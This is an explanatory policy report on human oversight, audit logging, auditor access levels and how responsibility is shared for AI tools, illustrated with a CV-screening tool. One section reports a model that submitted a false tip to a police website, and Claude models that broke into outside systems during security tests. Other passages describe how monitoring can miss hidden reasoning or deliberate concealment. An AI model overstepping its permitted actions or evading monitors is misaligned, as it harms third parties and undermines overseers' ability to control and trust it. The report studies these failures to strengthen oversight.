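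In a newer American experiment, people followed biased advice much more closely. Researchers at the University of Washington asked participants to choose three of five candidates to interview, with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. OwnYourAI's *The Overreliance Trap*, a vendor's summary, reports that the 528 participants almost perfectly replicated the AI's bias. Four of the five candidates had equal credentials, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, so participants could follow the recommendations without rejecting a better candidate. That may explain why they deferred more than the European professionals did. Bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations.

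Oversight does work in some settings. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites people who took over from self-driving cars in danger, British child-welfare experts who corrected bad algorithmic advice, and chatbot users who spotted factual errors. These overseers all seem to have had information that the system lacked or had misread. A driver can see the road, and a social worker may have met the family. But a recruiter usually has only the CV that the tool has already processed, and rarely finds out how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

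### When an agent takes many steps

A ranking tool gives the recruiter one output per applicant. An AI agent can carry out the whole task, from searching CV databases and reading applications to checking references, booking interviews and sending rejections, and each action depends on earlier ones. Suppose filling a vacancy takes 40 actions and the agent gets each one right 99.5 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 40 right is 0.995<sup>40</sup>, or about 82 per cent, so nearly one vacancy in five would involve at least one mistake.

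A control that makes the agent ask permission before each action is likely to have the recruiter approving by habit within days. With 50 vacancies a day, the agent makes 2,000 requests, of which about ten are wrong. The recruiter will typically approve a couple of hundred good requests before meeting a bad one, and so learns that "approve" is nearly always right. Approving also takes only one click, whereas checking means opening the file and working out the reason for the action while the job waits. The log will show 2,000 human approvals whether or not the recruiter checked the requests.

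An agent's steps can also look harmless one at a time. An agent might decide early on to count only references that it can confirm by telephone in German, and 13 steps later reject everyone without a confirmed reference. A recruiter could reasonably approve either step alone, but together they exclude most applicants who have worked abroad. The agent's manner may add to the problem. *Human oversight in the age of AI agents*, published by the compliance vendor Speeki, cites a Berkeley paper's warning that people over-trust agents that write in the first person and seem to have a personality. The experiments on reviewers mostly tested separate recommendations, so their results can only suggest how people behave over a long series of approvals.

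Human attention is better saved for actions that are hard to undo. If the agent can search and draft freely but needs approval to send a vacancy's rejections, the recruiter gets 50 requests a day instead of 2,000 and has more than nine minutes for each. The employer can also limit which files the agent may open, set alerts for unusual patterns, and have someone review a sample of finished vacancies from start to end. The draft European standard has categories for continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. It also has a clause on cases where a person cannot intervene in real time.

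A stop button is less useful for a fast agent, which may send 300 emails before anyone presses it. Stopping halfway can also cause trouble if half the applicants have received a rejection and the rest have a confirmed interview. Somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as a safe state for each task, and an auditor can test this by stopping the agent in the middle of a trial run.

### Planting known errors

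The most direct way to find out whether reviewers catch errors is to plant some in their work. Airport X-ray software already does this by inserting images of weapons into scans of real bags and recording whether the screener reacts. For the hiring tool, a tester could add 50 invented applications a month with plainly wrong rankings, such as a qualified nurse near the bottom of the list for a nursing job, and count how many the reviewers correct.

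This test would expose the employer with one reviewer. If she spends two minutes on each of 240 randomly chosen applications a day, she sees 6 per cent of the total and will come across about three of the 50 planted errors. She would miss the other 47 or so even with perfect judgement, and her certificate and written authority would not improve the score.

The test also has to include applications that the tool ranked correctly. A reviewer who reverses every ranking would catch all 50 errors but make the tool useless, so the test should measure both the share of errors caught and the share of correct rankings overturned. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 errors, the measured rate is 70 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly lie between 56 and 81 per cent. Divided among 17 reviewers, 50 errors come to about three each, far too few to judge an individual.

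This would take a large employer relatively little time. If an experienced recruiter needs half an hour to write each case and decide the right answer, 50 cases take 25 hours, and reviewing them takes less than two more. The total is about 1 per cent of the time that 17 reviewers would spend on real applications in a month. An employer with 40 applicants a month, however, would have more fake applications than real ones. Its vendor could supply the same cases to many customers to reduce the work for each, though the answers might leak.

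Planted errors show only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistake the tester thought of. Reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes, and they may be more alert than usual if fakes turn up more often than real errors. In hiring, the tester must also withdraw invented applicants before they take interview places from real ones. In a hospital, it would be safer to run the test on copies of old cases than to put a false result in a patient's file.

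Discrimination is harder to test this way, because a single biased ranking can look reasonable. The tester would need matched applications that differ only in one detail, such as the country of the degree. If reviewers let through 10 per cent of applications with domestic degrees and 6 per cent of those with foreign ones, the tester would need about 700 of each kind to detect the gap reliably. An employer of this size can more easily compare the results for real applicants after human review, although a gap there may have other causes. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring these results regularly, and also suggest reviewing the overrides, because their participants used some of them to discriminate.

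A shared standard could specify who writes the cases for such tests, how many to use, how to report misses and false alarms, and when to repeat the test after a model update. Each industry or its regulator would still have to choose its own pass mark, and could start by publishing the scores reviewers now achieve.

### How many companies have a policy

Few companies publicly report even a written policy on human oversight. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, uses information that the AI Company Data Initiative collected on 2,972 companies. It found that 12.4 per cent reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees their AI systems, while 40 per cent reported that their board or a board committee oversees AI. Only 15.4 per cent said they could trace the ethical impacts of their systems to a responsible person or organisation.

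The true share with an oversight policy is probably higher. A language model extracted most of the data from annual reports, company websites and similar documents, and recorded an answer only when the evidence was explicit. Analysts spot-checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could add to their entries. A firm with a good internal policy that it never mentioned in public would still count among the 87.6 per cent. However, the sample favours large companies, which are more likely than small ones to have staff for AI governance.

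Of the 836 companies that reported any kind of AI impact assessment, 28.7 per cent also reported an oversight policy, compared with about 6 per cent of the remaining companies (calculated by subtraction). Most companies that say they have looked for possible harm therefore do not say publicly that anyone has the job of stepping in. The initiative did not measure how often overseers catch mistakes, and it counts a company that tests its reviewers every month the same as one that mentions oversight in a single sentence of its annual report.

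## Turning auditability into records and access rights

To count how often its recruiters correct the hiring tool, an employer needs software that records each correction. A regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer also needs the employer to give them access to those records. The draft international standard on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), covers both recording and access by defining auditability as the capability of "collecting and making available" the evidence needed for an audit.

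### What companies have to log

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, these logs should help identify situations where the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, support monitoring after sale, and help the deployer monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, which must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified it. It sets none for hiring tools, so one vendor could log every score while another logs only unusual ones.

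Two unfinished standards supply some of the missing detail. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international draft provides the technical foundation and a European draft, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the Act. The international draft groups logging triggers into normal operation (a user's request, a software error), automated monitoring (signs of bias or drift) and human oversight (a recruiter's override). Each company uses its own risk assessment to choose which events to log, and must explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation. An auditor can therefore check that the criteria exist and that the log follows them, but two vendors' logs may be hard to compare.

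Developers have this freedom in choosing what to log because, according to CEN-CENELEC, they cannot fully know what is important until a system is running. The European draft, which Slovenia's standards body put out for comment in 2026, has a clause on continually reassessing the choice.

Much of the log content required by the international draft, as summarised in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), concerns software errors: the error code, its severity, any retries and how the system recovered. A tool that ranks foreign degrees too low produces no such error. The draft does list the detection of unwanted bias as an occasion for logging, but that helps only if monitoring detects the bias. For decisions about people, a common baseline would work better if it required a short, fixed list of facts to be logged for every decision.

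### How long logs last and who may change them

Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*.

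Six months is a short time to keep hiring logs. An applicant rejected in January may not learn until September that the employer also rejected others with foreign degrees, and by then the log may be gone. An inspector could argue that the purpose of a hiring tool calls for a longer period, but an employer that deletes its logs after six months can reply that this is the only specific retention period in the law.

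Neither article specifies who may alter a log. VDE explains that the international draft leaves each organisation to decide who can read, write or delete entries. An employer accused of discrimination would then control the main evidence against it.

Software can make changes to records visible. It computes a fingerprint of each entry, a short code that changes if even one character is edited, and includes it in the next entry. If somebody edits an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in the next one. The employer could hide the edit by recomputing the whole chain, so the employer would also have to send the latest fingerprint to an outsider every day. An auditor can later recompute the chain and compare its fingerprints with those the outsider received. This reveals changes to existing entries, but not events that the software never recorded.

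### One rejection in the log

Under the international draft, a log entry can include a time, a source, an event type, the content and a priority. Such an entry for one rejected applicant might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2028, 10:42:07, Berlin time |
| Source | Ranking software, version 4.2 |
| Event | Ranking produced |
| Case | Vacancy 2291, applicant 58317 |
| Input | Fingerprint of the CV file and a link to the stored copy |
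| Output | Score 41 out of 100, below the interview threshold of 60 |
| Priority | Normal |
| Linked entry | Recruiter 07 opened the case at 14:05:10 and confirmed the rejection at 14:05:17 |

A year later, this entry would settle some questions about the rejection but not others.

| Question | Can the entry answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which version ranked the applicant? | Yes |
| Which CV did the software read? | Yes, if the employer kept the file |
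| Did a person change the result? | Yes, the recruiter left it as it was |
| Did the recruiter read the CV carefully? | No, though seven seconds makes it unlikely |
| Why was the score 41? | No |
| Would a German degree have raised the score? | No, somebody would have to run version 4.2 again on an altered CV |
| Does the tool mark down foreign degrees in general? | No, that takes thousands of entries and a record of where each degree came from |

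The entry also shows little about how the recruiter and the software divided the work. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and versions are not enough for compliance when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or unused oversight. For instance, no field in the sample would show whether a manager had told recruiters to confirm every score below 50. Adding a menu of reasons for the recruiter's decision would help a little, but a busy recruiter will soon choose the same reason every time.

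### From querying a system to inspecting it

Answering several of these questions requires access to the system as well as its log. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes what auditors can do with different kinds of access.

With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and study the outputs. For the hiring tool, the auditor might submit 500 pairs of applications that differ only in the country of the degree. If only the domestic version clears the interview threshold in 90 pairs, and only the foreign version does in 20, chance is not a plausible explanation. The auditor can conclude that the tool disfavours foreign degrees in applications like these, but cannot tell why. The results also don't show how the tool treats very different applications, and there are too many possible inputs to test them all. A vendor that knows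 the test cases can also correct the tool's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

Access to internal documents, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, covers training data, code and the vendor's own test results. An auditor who reads them may learn things that queries could not establish, such as that nearly all the successful candidates in the training data had domestic degrees, or that the vendor measured the gap before release and sold the tool anyway.

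White-box access lets an auditor examine the model itself, including its weights and internal calculations. The auditor can work out which changes to a CV would move its score most, and so search for failures systematically instead of guessing. The auditor can also retrain a copy to see whether the model has harmful abilities that normal use does not reveal. Grey-box access gives a partial view, such as the probabilities behind each output. An auditor with full access to the model still needs the documents, because they cannot determine the training data from the weights.

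*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for starting with black-box access, in which auditors query the system. This is the minimum access an informative audit needs, it carries fewer risks than deeper access, and it yields concrete evidence of how the system behaves in practice. Auditors get that evidence only if they query the same version, with the same settings, that customers use.

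Both papers treat queries as useful and disagree only about when an auditor needs more than that. An auditor can expose a hiring tool's bias with fairly little effort by submitting paired applications, because they know what to look for and the fault shows up often. But queries are a poor way to rule out a rare failure that appears only under unusual instructions. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, and a baseline could require this of every audit with almost no extra work.

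### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on differences in auditors' access. The levels indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The paper's cost figures are rough estimates. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of the companies training the most capable models.

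| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions, a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, and practice that departs from the documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Partial view of the model, internal records, interviews across departments | Hidden training runs and problems outside the sampled areas |
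| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Full view of models, training data and decisions | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Hardware checks and unannounced inspections as well | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts the company's statements without verifying them, and can report only that a few weeks of testing found no evidence of a problem. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, which can expose selective reporting, and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in practice, AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4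 infeasible. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they would gain from more demand for audits, but they are frank about how little AAL-1 can establish.

These levels suit a few very large developers. A hiring vendor with 300 customers would have to collect $1,000 to $2,000 from each to pay for an audit at AAL-1 prices, although an audit of a ranking tool should cost less. The labels could still be useful in other industries. An employer comparing two audited vendors would learn a lot from knowing that one auditor spent three weeks sending queries and the other spent six months reading internal records.

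### Why methods from security audits fall short

A hiring tool built on a language model may score the same CV differently on each run, whereas a security auditor checking whether a company closed a former employee's account will get the same answer every time. If an application clears the interview threshold in 70 per cent of runs, two runs will disagree 42 per cent of the time, even though nothing has changed. An auditor who reruns a disputed case once therefore learns very little, while 100 runs would put the rate between roughly 61 and 79 per cent. The log also has to preserve the original output, because a later run may not reproduce it.

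Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks" because AI systems change so often. If a vendor updates its tool monthly and an auditor visits once a year, 11 of the 12 versions go into service without an audit.

They propose checking each thing as often as it changes. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor behaviour continuously. They would state which version and settings each conclusion covers, and the conclusion would lapse or drop to a lower level after a material change. Similarly, an aviation organisation that no longer meets the requirements because of a change must apply to amend its approval.

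Nobody has yet agreed on how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new check. One practical test would be to run the same 2,000 applications through the old and new versions and count the decisions that differ. If two runs of the old version disagree on 4 per cent of applications, a 5 per cent difference after an update means little, but a 20 per cent difference would justify bringing the auditor back. A shared baseline could set the method for all industries and let each industry choose its own threshold.

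Suppliers also hold much of the evidence. The hiring vendor can log what it sent to another company's model and what came back, but only the model's developer can see what happened in between. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so even a complete transcript may omit how a model reached its answer. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, if a company refuses access without a good reason. This pressures a company only if the auditor can withstand the consequences of publishing an unfavourable report.

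### A false tip to the police

In July 2026 Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. On 18 July the model filled in a form there indicating it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam.

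Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the false tip and similar cases as minimal. But records of the tip existed long before the police learned of it. An auditor who, on 19 July, checked only whether the website kept its submissions would have found nothing wrong.

Large volumes of records are difficult to review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for serious incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff discovered this gap in August while preparing records for METR, an outside evaluation organisation. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

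Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found no further cases of similar severity. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 85 working years. Software has to do most of the reading at this scale, so an auditor should test it with planted incidents, just as an employer can test its recruiters with planted errors.

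A logging rule therefore needs a rule for reviewing the logs. The international draft already requires the technical documentation, where applicable, to recommend how often to monitor relevant events. A baseline could also require automatic screening within a day, human review of flagged cases within a week, and a deadline for telling anyone affected. An auditor could check all three by comparing the time of each event with the time of its review.

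### Privacy, secrecy and storage

A useful hiring log contains a lot of personal data. The international draft allows companies to limit what they keep and to remove identifying details. VDE adds that outsiders may receive logs only if they have permission and can guarantee confidentiality, secure storage and eventual deletion. These measures reduce the privacy risk, but some also weaken the audit. A CV can identify the applicant even without a name, and if the employer deletes the applicant's education to prevent this, nobody can test for bias against foreign degrees. A reasonable compromise is to keep such details in a separate file that only an auditor or regulator can open, and to delete both the log and that file on a fixed date.

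Companies also fear that auditors will leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run any test on a model held on the company's computers without being able to copy it, or having them work in a secure room under a contract with penalties for leaks. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies considering a merger already let small, isolated teams read each other's confidential files. Tools that protect both the model and the auditor's tests are less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

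These precedents answer most of the objection to showing auditors documents. Routinely requiring access to a leading model's weights is harder to justify, because a company cannot undo a theft. Auditors can usually assess a hiring tool by querying it and reading documents, without access to its weights.

CEN-CENELEC acknowledges that logging adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down. Storage is a weak objection in hiring. An employer that receives 4,000 applications a day and keeps 200 kilobytes on each would accumulate less than 600 gigabytes of logs in two years, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. A company that analyses video around the clock would pay much more for storage. The draft lets it vary how often it records streaming data, for instance by recording more often during a cyberattack, but an investigator may later need a moment that fell between two recordings.

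## Dividing responsibility between model maker, vendor and user, and between industries

An employer can store hiring logs cheaply, but if the vendor runs the software, the employer must first get them from the vendor. Most AI products involve several companies, and when one of them neglects a control, each can blame the others. The American bank regulator OCC (2024) warned that AI makes it "easier to disclaim responsibility for bad outcomes" than any other recent technology does.

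### One CV-screening tool and three companies

Suppose a retailer with shops across the EU buys the hiring tool. The vendor's software sends each CV to a general-purpose language model that another company trained and runs, then converts the answer into a score out of 100. Under the EU AI Act, the retailer is the deployer of a high-risk system and the vendor is its provider. The model maker has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

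| Control | Who can perform it | Who holds the evidence | Who is liable in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the model's training data | Model maker | Model maker, with a shorter version for the vendor | Model maker |
| Test the tool for bias before sale | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
| Log every ranking | Vendor builds the function, and whoever runs the software operates it | Usually the vendor | Vendor for the function, each company for the logs it controls |
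| Give notice of a new model version | Model maker, then vendor | Model maker | Depends mostly on the contracts |
| Test the tool again after a model change | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
| Give a competent recruiter time and authority | Retailer | Retailer | Retailer |
| Explain a rejection to the applicant | Retailer, with facts from the vendor | Retailer and vendor | Retailer |
| Compare results for different groups of applicants | Vendor and retailer | Vendor has the scores, retailer has the hiring decisions | Both |

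The retailer fully controls only one of the eight, the recruiter's time and authority. Yet a rejected applicant would normally sue the retailer, because the retailer decided whom to interview. A company that neglects its duties under the AI Act may have to pay a fine, but not to the applicant.

Suing the vendor is harder. The EU's new product-liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but according to their preamble, discrimination does not by itself make a producer liable. In the United States, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination case against the software company Workday as an agent of the employers that used its tools. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminated. The model maker is even further removed from the applicant, who may never learn its name.

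### Three ways to divide the duties

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix divides responsibility in the most detail. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) lists its five roles as model providers, cloud service providers, orchestrated service providers, application providers and AI customers. The hiring vendor is an application provider and the retailer is an AI customer. There may also be an orchestrated service provider, which runs a platform that connects models to business software, between the vendor and the model maker. The matrix assigns some controls to one role and marks others as shared, according to Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*.

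One control requires an independent assessment at least once a year. The vendor hires the assessor, and the retailer reads the report for gaps that matter to its own use. If the assessor finds a fault, the vendor fixes it and the retailer checks that the fix works for that use.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advise buyers to use the contract to require an "Application Assurance Report" before signing and at intervals afterwards, with a right to audit the evidence behind it, rather than assess every supplier behind a vendor. The buyer then reviews how the vendor vets its own suppliers and checks a few samples. This is realistic for a retailer, but the retailer then relies heavily on the vendor's judgement of the model maker. The credentials the guidelines suggest reviewing, such as a SOC 2 report and penetration tests, concern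 security and would not show that the tool marks down foreign degrees.

Elsewhere, the Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) include fairness in the vendor's compliance audits. Under the customer guidelines, the buyer should monitor outputs for fairness and document where each company's audit responsibilities begin and end. The two companies therefore still have to agree on which of them checks for what.

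Other groups divide responsibility differently. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, has a five-layer framework with separate specifications for AI bought as finished software, as a platform or as infrastructure. A vendor whose customers use both schemes has to describe the same division of work twice.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a retailer becomes the provider of an AI tool if it puts its own brand on the tool, substantially modifies it, or adapts a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk purpose. In the case of rebranding, the retailer and the original provider can divide the duties differently by contract.

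A company could change a system's purpose almost by accident. If the retailer's personnel department sets up a general office chatbot to rank applicants, the retailer could become the provider of a high-risk hiring system and need the full quality-management system described in Article 17. The chatbot's original provider must then cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. If the terms of use contain a sentence to that effect, the retailer could have a provider's duties without the documents it needs to fulfil them.

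Where nobody changes roles, Article 25 requires the vendor and its suppliers, including the model maker, to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the vendor needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Commission's AI Office may recommend voluntary template contract terms. Teichmann, writing on how the Act divides duties along the value chain, recommends more regulatory guidance and technical standards to support this part of the law.

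ISO/IEC 42001 leaves it to each company to divide responsibility. Under the three controls on outside parties in its reference list, a company should allocate responsibilities between itself and its suppliers, partners and customers, make sure that what it buys fits its approach to responsible AI, and take account of customers' needs. A vendor's documents might assign bias monitoring to its customers, while a retailer that buys from the vendor assigns it to the vendor. Both companies could pass their audits, because each has allocated the duty and neither auditor sees the other company's documents.

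### A model update that nobody tests

Suppose that 10 per cent of applicants with domestic degrees and 9 per cent of those with foreign degrees meet the tool's interview threshold. The model maker then replaces the model behind its service, and the rate for applicants with foreign degrees falls to 6 per cent while the rate for those with domestic degrees stays the same. The model maker tested the new version on general tasks but has never seen the vendor's scoring. The vendor didn't change its own code, so its release procedure did not require a new test. The retailer's recruiters see the same screen as before.

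Testing the model alone would not have revealed the problem, which arises from how the vendor uses the model. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) makes the same argument about AI agents in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), saying that assessing the underlying model cannot establish whether a deployment is properly controlled. AIUC also lists a new model version among the changes that should trigger a targeted reassessment. AIUC sells certification and would gain from more assessments, but in this case a retest by the vendor would have been enough.

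Somebody could also notice the gap in the results, but to detect it reliably they would need about 400 applicants with foreign degrees and many more with domestic ones. If one applicant in 20 has a foreign degree, an employer with 4,000 applications a day reaches 400 in two days. A small chain of shops with 40 applications a month would need almost 17 years. A vendor that pooled the results of 300 such customers would need about three weeks. A baseline should therefore give this duty to the vendor, because giving it to every employer would achieve nothing at the small ones.

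Contracts can prevent vendors from pooling scores to look for bias. Buyers reasonably worry that vendors will use their data to train new products, and the Health Sector Coordinating Council offers hospitals sample clauses that restrict such training. A restriction worded too broadly also stops the vendor from pooling scores, so the contract should treat training and monitoring separately.

A good contract could have prevented the failure by requiring the model maker to give the vendor 30 days' notice and keep the old version running in the meantime. The vendor would also have had to repeat its bias test and send the retailer the results before switching. But a vendor that spends €20,000 a year on a model is unlikely to get a leading developer to negotiate terms. Large buyers can struggle too. The Health Sector Coordinating Council reports that vendors shift risk to health-care organisations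 through one-sided terms, and that some refuse to sign the patient-data agreements that American privacy law requires.

Compensation clauses help less than they appear to. Suppose the retailer pays the vendor €50,000 a year and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If 150 applicants each win €2,000, the retailer owes €300,000 and can recover only a sixth of it from the vendor. Even if the vendor's liability were unlimited, compensation could not replace missing logs.

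If a buyer can't get enough information about a product, it can limit what the product does. The FSB's June 2026 consultation draft suggests extra testing, closer human oversight or use only in low-risk work. If these measures are not enough, an institution may decide not to use the product at all. In one of the draft's examples, the vendor of a language model admitted that it did not fully understand how the model reached its outputs. The insurer that bought the model had it draw on the company's own documents, gave it to only some claims staff, and let none of its output go directly to customers. The insurer still didn't know how the model worked, but employees had a chance to catch mistakes before they harmed anyone.

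### Who is responsible inside one company

A contract can make the model maker responsible for giving notice of an update, but a particular person at the company still has to send it. Measure 8.1 of the EU's code of practice applies to developers of the most advanced models. It sets out four responsibilities for the most serious, or "systemic", risks and describes who would normally hold each.

| Responsibility | Task | Usual holder |
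|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages the risks | A board committee |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Help the owners and check on their work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Report to the board on whether the arrangements are adequate | Internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

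Dividing responsibility keeps the person who wants to release a model from being the only judge of its risks. If a head of product is eager to launch, the chief risk officer can ask for the missing test results, and internal audit can later check whether anyone produced them. Smaller companies may use simpler arrangements, since a firm of 12 people cannot assign a separate executive to each task.

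The Commission's October 2026 report on these rules, by DG CNECT, explains that developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they allocate responsibility. Measure 8.2 requires them to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 covers risk culture and is meant to ensure that those people take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk. DG CNECT interprets the measures by their wording, context and purpose, and also considers *effet utile*, the principle that an EU rule should have practical effect. On that principle, it would be hard to defend appointing a chief risk officer without providing the computing time to run tests. The report also includes a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, which should make vague allocations easier to spot.

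Measure 8.1 would do little for the applicants with foreign degrees, because a biased CV score is unlikely to count as a systemic risk. But the retailer could copy the measure's structure. Its personnel director would be responsible for the risks of the hiring tool, a compliance officer would monitor them, internal audit would test the arrangements and a board committee would oversee them all. Under a similar rule in the FSB draft, financial institutions should assign monitoring of an AI system to staff who did not help build it.

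### What health and finance add

The vendor can also sell the tool to a hospital and a bank, and each industry has its own new guidance. The health council's April 2026 guide is voluntary and covers the process from deciding whether a hospital needs AI to retiring the product. It builds on NIST's AI framework and an existing health-sector guide to supply-chain risk.

The FSB published its final list of 12 practices on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that these are also voluntary and that revisions after the consultation covered AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. Supervisors may still expect banks to follow the practices. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, says they bring together what major financial regulators already expect and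 are likely to influence supervision.

The table compares the health guide and the FSB draft with what general baselines such as the AI Controls Matrix and NIST's framework have in common.

| Subject | Common ground | Health adds | Finance adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Assess each use before deployment | Four levels, based on patient safety, operations and money | The importance of the use to the institution |
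| Suppliers | Ask for evidence and check it | Agreements on patient data | Exit plans in case a supplier fails |
| Human oversight | Match it to the risk | Clinicians make the final decision in some uses | Human or dual approval for large payments by AI agents |
| Changes | Assess again after a significant change | Trials in a separate environment before patient use | Closer monitoring of models that update themselves |
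| Incidents | Plan how to respond | Return to an earlier version of the model | Joint exercises with suppliers across the sector |

### A common core or separate rulebooks

Supporters of a common core can point to the middle of this table and to how each industry's guidance borrows from general standards. The health guide says it enhances existing vendor checks rather than replacing them, and the FSB draft says institutions can use ISO/IEC 42001 certificates as one source of assurance. Some methods also transfer easily between industries. In an FSB example, a lender's consumer experts removed seemingly harmless inputs from a credit model after finding that they were correlated with characteristics the lender must not use. A hiring vendor could do the same with the country where an applicant earned a degree.

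This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because committees that start from NIST's framework will naturally arrive at similar headings. No study in either industry's guidance compares the results of a common core with those of separate rules.

The CV-screening tool is a better argument for common rules. The health guide rates a system by its effect on patient safety, operations and finances. A hospital could rate the tool low or medium risk, because a recruiter reviews the ranking and no patient is directly at risk. Under the AI Act the same tool is high-risk, because it can keep people from getting jobs. People writing rules for one industry will tend to concentrate on those the industry usually harms, and may overlook job applicants. Common rules for hiring tools would protect applicants in hospitals, banks and shops.

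Advocates of separate rules reply that general documents leave out what a specialist needs. The FSB draft acknowledges that transparency tools such as model cards are generally not tailored to finance. A card may describe how a developer built a model without explaining how a bank can safely connect the model to its own systems. The draft suggests cards written for the sector, like the one Savinykh and Bucicoiu proposed for banks' vendors.

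Existing regulation strengthens the case against a general baseline. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve told banks to keep an inventory of their models, monitor the models' performance and have people independent of the developers validate them. A bank that does this well gains little from a baseline that repeats these requirements in different words.

Medical-device rules go further than general baselines, which have nothing as precise. In the EU, an outside body must assess most AI that diagnoses or helps to treat patients before it goes on sale, and the manufacturer needs a quality-management system. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a plan for future changes to a device's model, including how the manufacturer will test each one. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

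EU lawmakers have partly accepted the argument about overlap. A bank that provides a high-risk AI system can meet most of Article 17 of the AI Act by following financial rules on internal governance. It must still meet the Act's own requirements on risk management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents, evidently because lawmakers did not consider the financial rules sufficient on these subjects.

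Separate rulebooks also leave gaps inside their own industries. The health guide describes wearable monitors for home use and software that listens to consultations as outside FDA regulation. Retail has no AI supervisor comparable to a bank's or a device maker's. If every industry wrote only its own rules, a retailer buying an AI tool would have little to follow, and the model maker would face different questions from each industry it supplied.

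A common core of standards should cover work that suppliers do once for all their customers, such as describing training data, announcing model changes and recording decisions. Some uses, such as hiring, need the same rules in every industry. Industry regulators should set the limits that depend on what can go wrong, such as how many cancers a scanner may miss or how large a payment an AI agent may make without human approval. Where strong regulation already covers a control, as medical-device law does for many model updates, evidence of compliance with it should count towards meeting the core standards.

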